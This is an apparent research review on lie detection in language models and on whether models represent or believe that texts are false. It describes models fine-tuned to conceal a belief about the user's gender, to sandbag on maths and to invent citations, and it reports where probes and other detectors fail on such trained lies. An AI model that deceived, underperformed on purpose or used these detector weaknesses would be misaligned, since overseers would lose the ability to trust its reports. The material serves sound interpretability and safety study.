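If a model answered a question correctly before training and gives a false answer afterward, that change alone doesn't show that it still represents the right answer and is hiding it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, used a random selector to show why. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B read a log containing seven warnings and had to say whether there were more than five. Before either model answered, Shkolnikov measured which answer it gave the higher probability. An outside program then picked one of the two answers at random, without access to the correct answer or the model's probabilities.

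The program returned the false answer about 53% of the time, roughly what a coin toss would produce, although the models preferred the true answer in most cases. The experiment is more a demonstration than a discovery. Someone who read only the transcripts would see a system misreporting facts available to it, but nothing in the system had selected the answers for being false.

Models also normally sample each token at random according to its probability, so they sometimes produce an answer to which they give a lower probability. In Shkolnikov's tests, under the usual sampling settings, Gemma could produce the false answer in 123 of 480 cases and Qwen in 31 of 480. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false. Sometimes a model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, but it could have misread the log.

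Changing the circumstances gives better evidence about why a model gives an answer. Shkolnikov had the models play a trading agent that had acted on inside information, then asked whether it had received any. When the prompt stated that the manager reading the report didn't already know about the tip, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The models were therefore sensitive to what the manager knew, as a predictor of a skilled liar's words should be. But the effect shrank to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when the questions were worded negatively.

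A common way to label lies is to compare a model's answer under pressure with its answer to the same question without pressure. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts that belief under pressure. They tried to avoid obvious role-play and prompts that might change the model's belief.

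Smith and colleagues doubt that these precautions are enough. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, describing its rigid posture and calm expression before declaring that all was secure. It seems to have treated the prompt as a writing exercise, and if so, it was not trying to mislead the user. A prompt may also change what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very difficult to make Gemini give up the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

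Even a deliberate falsehood may not be deceptive. In one test, a user asked a question about viruses, demanded a single letter as the reply, and said that a correct answer would help them build a biological weapon while a wrong one would make the project fail. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then added that it had done so to disrupt the plan. The model met the test's standard for knowing the answer was wrong, but it was refusing openly.

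Fine-tuning doesn't avoid these problems. Smith and colleagues note that it normally shapes a model's behavior rather than its beliefs. Researchers can try to implant a belief first, but they then have to check whether the model holds it, using the same kinds of evidence they would need for any other model.

### Models trained to lie

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to build models whose lies they could verify. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false at the time. When they reviewed seven families of earlier models trained to deceive, they found little evidence that most of them lied in this sense. For example, one model was trained to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender, but it assumed that the user was a man 23% of the time.

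Thirteen newly trained models, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, write out their reasoning before they answer. One kind believes that the user is a woman, another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English, and another makes up academic citations. The first kind uses the feminine form when it translates "I was very pleased" into French. If the user asks directly whether it knows their gender, it writes in its reasoning that it does and that it should deny this, then denies it in its answer.

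The researchers kept only the answers for which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. But they had trained the models on examples of such reasoning, so the reasoning could itself be a learned pattern of output. To check this, they tested the models on new tasks in which the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. The models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of these tasks when based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% when based on Qwen 3.6. The models that did badly on maths reasoned about doing badly on 94% of new maths questions, including ones disguised as interview puzzles.

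They then tested four ways of detecting lies. The Apollo probe reads the hidden states while the model gives its answer. For the Did-You-Lie probe, the model is asked whether it has just lied, and the probe reads the hidden state at its "yes" or "no". The third method looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, which are asked after the answer. The fourth is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which judges the written reasoning together with the answer.

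All four methods were better at detecting lies that a prompt had requested when the model was more capable. The researchers tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and the rank correlation between capability and accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the methods. The table compares results for prompted and trained lies on the Qwen models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a method detects and the share of honest answers it labels honest, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold chosen, is in brackets.

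| Method | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.75) |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 (0.87) | 0.65 (0.75) |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 (0.93) | 0.50 (0.62) |

The three methods became much less accurate on trained lies but kept some signal. The Apollo probe, with an AUC of 0.75, still tended to score lies above honest answers. Its balanced accuracy was close to chance partly because the researchers had set its threshold using ordinary conversations, which worked poorly for the trained models.

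Training may not be the main reason for the drop, either. Cooney and colleagues also prompted models that had not been trained to tell this lie, instructing them to hold and conceal a belief about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions did poorly there too, so they detect this kind of lie poorly whether or not a model has been trained to tell it. They probably did better in the main prompted test because its honest and dishonest answers came with different instructions, which a detector could pick up. In the gender tests, the model lied about gender and was honest about matters such as hair colour under the same instructions. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its lower score on the trained models is better evidence that fine-tuning had changed the signal it relies on.

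The judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but the selection of test cases favoured it, because the researchers had kept only the lies for which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would do with a model that conceals its beliefs in its reasoning as well as its answers.

Most of these lies also concern the model's behavior or the information it has about the user, rather than ordinary facts such as the capital of France. The researchers did not test whether a direction for ordinary facts survived the training. A detector could miss every lie about the user's gender even if the model still perfectly separated true statements about France's capital from false ones. The test also could not include lies that left no trace in the model's reasoning, because the researchers would have had no grounds for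 calling them lies.

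## Whether such a representation counts as knowledge

Suppose a model's hidden states separate "The capital of France is Rome" from "The capital of France is Paris", and the difference affects what the model predicts next. Someone could accept this and still deny that the model knows the sentence about Rome is false. Most philosophers think that knowing something requires at least believing it and being right not just by luck. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether a language model can have beliefs, and what those beliefs would be about.

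### The sceptical argument

The case against runs as follows:

1. Training rewards a model only for predicting text.
2. Whatever the model comes to represent, it represents because doing so helps it predict text.
3. The model therefore represents how texts continue and not how things are.

On this view, a falsity signal only registers that passages of one kind tend to precede passages of another.

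Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a model's internal mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob and a simple chatbot which country lies south of Rwanda, and both answer "Burundi". Shanahan says that Bob knows a fact about Africa, while the model underneath the chatbot has only calculated that "Burundi" is a likely next word. He thinks it is a serious mistake to confuse the two. The model uses the same process to complete "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star", where there is no fact to know, and to complete sentences about Neil Armstrong and Frodo, although only Armstrong existed.

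That conclusion looks too strong if it means that true and false sentences must have the same effect inside a model. In the small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, only true pairs cancelled. But a sceptic can reply that those networks responded only to whether a pair matched the usual one in their training text.

Shanahan also argues, independently of the training objective, that having beliefs about the world requires being able to revise them in response to evidence from the world. A person can check a map, ask someone else or argue the point, but a model by itself has only its text. Shanahan allows that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia contains the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda, without believing it.

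In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that this claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. Some readers had taken it to mean that a system built on next-word prediction could never have beliefs, which Shanahan rejects. Shanahan thinks the word becomes more appropriate as systems gain vision, tools and bodies. A person asked whether a pot is full can walk over, look inside and change what they say. A text-only chatbot can't do anything like this, but an agent that runs a program and rewrites it when it fails comes much closer. Most experiments on false context give the model nothing to consult except the prompt, so by Shanahan's standard they could hardly establish belief, whatever they found in the hidden states.

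### Whose belief it would be

Even if a model's text expresses beliefs, they may belong to a character. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give three reasons a person might say something false: honest error, deliberate deception, or a habit of making things up. They argue that a dialogue system can literally only make things up, because it has no beliefs or intentions of its own, but that it can play a character who is mistaken or deceitful.

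They also suggest how to tell the three apart from behaviour. If you regenerate an answer many times, an invented one will vary widely, while an honest error will stay much the same. A deceptive answer may also be stable, but it should change with what the listener knows. In their example, a dishonest car dealer talks to one buyer who knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. We would expect the dealer to lie to the first about age and to the second about mileage, so someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can expose the deception.

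Calling the dealer a character changes who holds the belief, but to lie selectively about age and mileage, the system must still have the true figures available, or at least keep track of which figures each buyer could check. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on how a model represents its characters internally. They mainly discuss models trained only on prediction, and say that further training may blur the line between the system and its characters.

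Andreas argues that if a model learns from authors with incompatible beliefs, those beliefs exist only for the individual authors it is modelling in a given context. Andreas reports that GPT-3 answered about 38% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully with a standard prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. These results fit Andreas's view, but a model with one set of beliefs could also produce them by varying how faithfully it reported those beliefs.

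The remark is most convincing when authors are divided. In Andreas's encyclopedia, with its A-type and B-type authors, neither set of propositions had priority. Ordinary text is much less evenly split, and nearly everyone who names the capital of France writes "Paris". A model can store that association once and handle the exceptions separately. This default could be a belief of the model as a whole or of the most common kind of author. On a question such as France's capital, the two descriptions predict the same behaviour.

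A chatbot's beliefs might belong to its Assistant persona. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account in which prediction training teaches a model many personas, and later training selects and refines one, the helpful Assistant. Models fine-tuned to speak as a historical figure usually withdrew that figure's errors when challenged, which offers some support for a default persona of this kind.

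### Truth as a means to prediction

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that the sceptical conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. An investor may care only about profit, but that doesn't mean the investor has no beliefs about companies. Decision theory makes the point precisely. An ideal decision-maker chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

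$$EU(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of each possible state of the world and $U(a,s)$ is how good the result would be. The investor's goal appears only in $U$, but the calculation is impossible without $P$. In the same way, a model trained only to predict text might track truth because doing so improves its predictions.

This shows that a truth-tracking model is possible, which is all Levinstein and Herrmann claim. They cite evolutionary models in which accurate beliefs bring little advantage, or in which an organism does better not to form beliefs at all. They conclude that whether a particular language model tracks truth is largely an empirical question. The entropy calculation gives one measure of the pressure to track truth. This pressure disappears when all the training text is true.

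The comparison with an investor can also help the sceptic. A trader who plans to sell within the hour can profit by predicting what other traders will think a company is worth, while ignoring what it is really worth. Someone predicting text is in the same position whenever the writers share a misconception. Levinstein and Herrmann also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept that a model tracks something like truth and still deny that the internal variable is the kind of thing that can be true or false. They think researchers need to identify the latent variables that models use and work out what would make such a variable a claim about the world.

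Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the bolder conclusion that language models do represent the world. They respond to the objection that models are only trained to predict text by arguing that some grasp of physics would help a model predict a physics textbook. They add that human learning also involves a lot of statistical pattern recognition, so the objection risks ruling out human understanding as well.

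Another objection is that models merely memorise text and apply shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein answer it with examples of small networks that researchers have studied closely. One network learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. A probe read the contents of each square from the network's hidden states with a 1.7% error rate, and editing those states changed which moves the network predicted. The network also played equally well in games that began with an opening move absent from its training data. Another network learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Much later it developed a general method equivalent to adding angles around a circle, and then lost the memorised answers.

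These results rule out pure memorisation in the networks studied, but they are weaker evidence that the networks have knowledge of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, which makes some sequences of moves legal and others not. They also cite evidence that the Othello network chooses its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. Marking a game as false would also not help a network trained on legal games to predict moves. The experiments therefore support the idea that a model can represent facts, but they do not test whether it represents a text as contradicting them.

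On one family of theories, what an internal state represents depends on what it was selected to do. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training meets this requirement, because it retains whatever reduces the loss, much as natural selection retains whatever helps an animal survive. This still leaves open what the state represents, as their own example shows. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution favoured these states because such objects are often flies. According to the philosopher Karen Neander, the states represent small, dark, moving objects rather than flies. By the same reasoning, a falsity signal might represent a clash with what people usually write, even if training favoured it because most such clashes are errors. If the signal then fails to mark "Sydney is Australia's capital" as false, we can say either that it misrepresents the truth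 or that it correctly represents common opinion.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about belief than about representation. Beliefs also have to guide action together with stable goals, and they consider the instability of models' outputs perhaps the most serious threat to attributing beliefs. One could reply that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. But in the scripted argument between two copies of a model, the truth direction shifted with each change of speaker, so on this view even one conversation would contain two believers. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that outputs may vary because the model doesn't always say what it believes. They leave open whether models internally mark sentences as true or false and use those marks to generate text.

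The philosopher Grace Helton argues that a mental state is a belief only if the person can revise it in response to strong counter-evidence. A deployed model's weights are usually frozen, so nothing stored in them seems to qualify. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model's temporary states can still change as it reads. On this account, a signal that the context is false might pass Helton's test even if a stored fact failed it, because the signal arises anew in each context. But this reply works only if the changes are responses to evidence. Telling a model that it is opposite day also changes its answers, without giving it any evidence that the original answers were wrong.

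### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

The usual ways of measuring belief don't work well on a model. To find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely, you can have them pick one and pay them a dollar if it happens, but a model has no obvious use for the dollar. Researchers can, however, inspect and edit a model's internal states far more easily than a person's, so Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose judging those states directly. They count a representation as belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across topics and used by the model.

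Accuracy means that the representation should usually be right about claims the model is in a position to know. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and a mostly wrong representation can't. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since someone who controls a model's training text could mislead it completely. They rejected this because reasonableness is much harder to test.

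Probes for falsity in Llama 3 8B exceed 95% accuracy on simple, settled facts. But most people accept such facts and anyone can look them up, so a probe could be detecting "true and easily verified online" rather than truth alone and be just as accurate.

Levinstein and Herrmann had already shown that accuracy can be misleading. They rebuilt an early truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell on LLaMA 30b, an older Meta model. They trained it on statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" and then tested it on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the probes' accuracy at three late layers.

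| Statements tested | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, negations about companies in training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Facts about companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated company facts, no negations in training | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
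| Negated company facts, negated scientific facts in training | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would be right about a negation only when it was wrong about the original statement, so it would score about 18% on the negated scientific facts. The actual probes scored higher than that but below chance. Even after training on the original statements and on negations from another topic, they scored only slightly above chance.

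Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, did no better on these statements and their negations, with accuracy between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave an average score of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one, so it had learned to detect the negation. These failures are better evidence about the probes than about the model. Marks and Tegmark later included negations in their training data and found directions that transferred much better.

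Coherence requires that a model's beliefs fit together. If it accepts "Paris is in France", it should reject "Paris is not in France", and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as equivalent. The representation should also cover combinations of claims, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model's probabilities for odd and even should add up to 1.

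Farquhar and colleagues showed that coherence alone can't identify truth, and the evidence that the falsity signal is coherent is mixed. Directions trained with negations pass the simplest test of coherence fairly well. But Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found nearly perpendicular directions for "true" and "false", so a statement could score high on both. And when Davidson and colleagues retrained models to change an answer to an invented fact, the models accepted the old answer as well as the new one.

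Uniformity is the condition closest to the strongest claim about necessity, that a model uses one feature for falsehood across capitals, translations and sums. Herrmann and Levinstein require a single method of reading the representation to work on every topic, and they count the same direction reversed for some subjects as a different method. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers did transfer to Spanish translations. But after the conversation about chakras, the probe's readings reversed for questions on that topic and not for general facts, which is a clear failure of uniformity for that probe.

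Herrmann and Levinstein describe the uniformity condition as pragmatic, because researchers can't make much use of a representation that they have to find again for each new topic. They accept that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense. A lack of uniformity is therefore a serious problem for anyone building a lie detector, but weaker evidence that the model fails to keep track of what is true.

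The remaining condition, use, is that the representation must function as a belief in producing the model's output. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate it with an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. If he says a share will rise, you correctly predict that it will fall. Your predictions come entirely from what he says, but they aren't his beliefs, because he invests according to his own forecasts. Similarly, a probe trained with labels can extract an accurate answer from hidden states that the model uses in some quite different way.

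Researchers usually test whether a model uses such a representation by steering the model along it. Steering tended to make the right answer more probable in Llama 3 8B, but in the Gemma model told to deceive rivals, steering along the direction that reliably tracked truth had little effect on the answer.

Herrmann and Levinstein also describe a more demanding test, in which a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain and researchers edit its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the model treats the claim as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was using the representation as a belief about umbrellas. Most steering experiments on truth measure only whether the model calls a statement true or completes it correctly, which it could do without applying the claim to anything else. The test also has to allow for different goals, since an honest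 speaker and a liar both perform better with true beliefs but say different things.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. Humans mostly keep their beliefs from day to day and change them for reasons. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that it may be reasonable to require some stability within a single conversation, but they think the methods for testing this are too undeveloped. The question is more pressing because some conversations have reversed a truth direction.

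### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The four conditions concern internal states. Some philosophers, called interpretationists, think that a system has beliefs if its behaviour is best explained by supposing that it does, whatever its internal states are. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder tested a version of this idea on nine models.

Each model answered 16 questions about every case, with 500 cases in each of three areas. The cases concerned whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. Some questions required a probability and others a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

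If a model has a belief about a case, one number should predict all its answers. Smolin and Wilder call this number $z$, the model's degree of belief that the event is true, and infer it from the answers. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assume that

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{\Pr(\text{no})}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta_j>0$$

A higher $z$ must therefore make "yes" more probable. The values of $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ determine how strong the belief must be before the model acts on it, and how sharply its behaviour changes at that point. These restrictions matter because a single number could encode almost any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough.

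For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could predict the decisions from the $z$ they inferred from the probability questions, and vice versa. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. They remained accurate for areas and types of question that the researchers had not used to fit the formula. Weaker models were much less predictable and responded differently to equivalent choices, such as whether to take a bet that wins two points or loses one, and whether to act when told to do so above a probability of one third. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers together.

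The study also bears on whether a model has one fixed set of beliefs or has beliefs only in context. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. Differences between the passages accounted for about half the variation in the answers. But answers after one passage still helped predict answers after another, so the belief seems to come partly from the weights and partly from the particular conversation.

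Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The number $z$ might describe a consistent Assistant character, which can be consistent without being true. They also didn't compare true contexts with false ones, though the Werewolf transcripts presumably contain many lies.

Their method could help make that comparison. If a model playing opposite day keeps its belief but reverses its answers, its answers to questions inside the game should require a negative $\beta_j$, while its answers to questions outside the game should still indicate the original $z$. If the model has changed its belief, its answers should indicate a new $z$ both inside and outside the game.

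### An actor, a historian, a student and a table

In this debate, "knowing" can refer to three abilities: knowing a fact, knowing that a text is false, and knowing how the false text continues. Ordinary cases show that a person can have one of these abilities without another.

An actor playing a murderer says, "I was at home all evening." The actor knows that the line is false in the play and isn't trying to deceive anyone. Another actor might learn the same part phonetically, in a language they don't speak, and would know only what comes next in the script. The audience couldn't tell the two actors apart until the actors had to improvise.

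Shanahan and colleagues compare a dialogue system to an improviser because the system doesn't settle on a character in advance. It can play twenty questions without choosing an object at the start. When asked to reveal the answer, it names something that fits its earlier replies, and it may name something else if the user regenerates the response. (A system that can write private notes could record a choice.) Consistent behaviour can therefore make a system seem to hold a hidden fact when it doesn't. But improvising a skilled liar requires more than consistency, as the story of the thief and the stolen ring showed.

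An actor also knows that the scene is staged. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* reports that larger and newer models, when asked directly, found most scenarios in the MASK lying benchmark unconvincing. Such a model might represent a claim as false and the scenario as invented without intending to deceive, so a detector would have no deceptive intention to find.

A historian who studies flat-earth pamphlets can read half of one and write a convincing second half. The historian knows how such pamphlets argue, and also knows that the Earth is round and the pamphlet is wrong. A sincere flat-earther could continue it just as well, perhaps better, without knowing either of those facts. Skill at continuing the pamphlet is therefore no evidence that a writer recognises it as false. The two writers would differ on other tasks, such as correcting the pamphlet or planning a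 flight across the Pacific. In Andreas's example of Pat and the bowling ball, GPT-3 did something like what the historian does, though mimicry could also explain that result.

Suppose three students memorise an answer sheet full of errors and give the same answers in a test. The first never learned the subject, and can reproduce "7 × 8 = 54" without knowing the right answer or that this one is wrong. The second learned the subject and is playing a joke, so knows that the answer is 56 and that 54 is wrong. The third trusts the sheet and comes to believe it, and so uses 54 when working out the price of eight seven-dollar tickets. The attention heads that copy wrong labels from a prompt resemble the first student, since they would copy right labels in the same way. Models that apply an implanted falsehood to new problems look more like the third.

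A table could list every opening a liar might write, together with what liars write next. It would predict perfectly for any opening it lists, yet it would have no knowledge. A model could in principle give the same outputs, so no finite set of correct predictions proves that it has more than a table. This is less worrying when the table would have to be enormous. For example, a text might give a capital for each of three different countries out of 200, where each answer could be any of 200 cities. There are about 63 trillion such texts, and a table would need a row for each. A model could handle them all by storing 200 facts and comparing each statement with them. Good performance on new combinations is therefore strong evidence against a pure table, though a model might still rely on something in between, such as the thousands of narrow rules in the Othello network.

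| Case | Knows the fact | Knows that the text is false | Knows how it goes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor who understands the play | Yes, within the story | Yes | Yes |
| Actor who learned the sounds | No | No | Yes, if scripted |
| Historian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sincere flat-earther | No | No | Yes |
| Student who only memorised the sheet | No | No | Yes, for those questions |
| Student playing a joke | Yes | Yes | Yes |
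| Table of liars' sentences | No | No | Yes, for listed openings |

Each ability requires different evidence. A change in output, such as the fall in accuracy on opposite day, shows that a model has learned something about how false text continues. It can't show that the model has either of the other two abilities, because the flat-earther and the table would also pass that test.

To show that a model knows a fact, researchers need evidence that it can apply the fact in tasks that don't repeat the familiar wording. Current models do this inconsistently. Elhelo and colleagues found that OLMo 3 often couldn't retrieve a fact in one format even when it could retrieve the same fact in another.

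Knowing that a text is false requires having the relevant fact and comparing the text with it. The clearest example of this comparison is the cancellation in the small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues built, where one can trace it through the weights. In large models, the closest equivalent is the probes that detect a conflict between a passage and the model's memory, but they may partly respond to oddities in the passages.

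A more direct test would remove one stored fact, such as the link between France and Paris, and leave the rest of the model intact. If the falsity signal depends on that fact, it should disappear for "The capital of France is Rome" and remain for "The capital of Japan is Rome". A signal based on the style of the text, or on how often liars write such sentences, should remain for both sentences.
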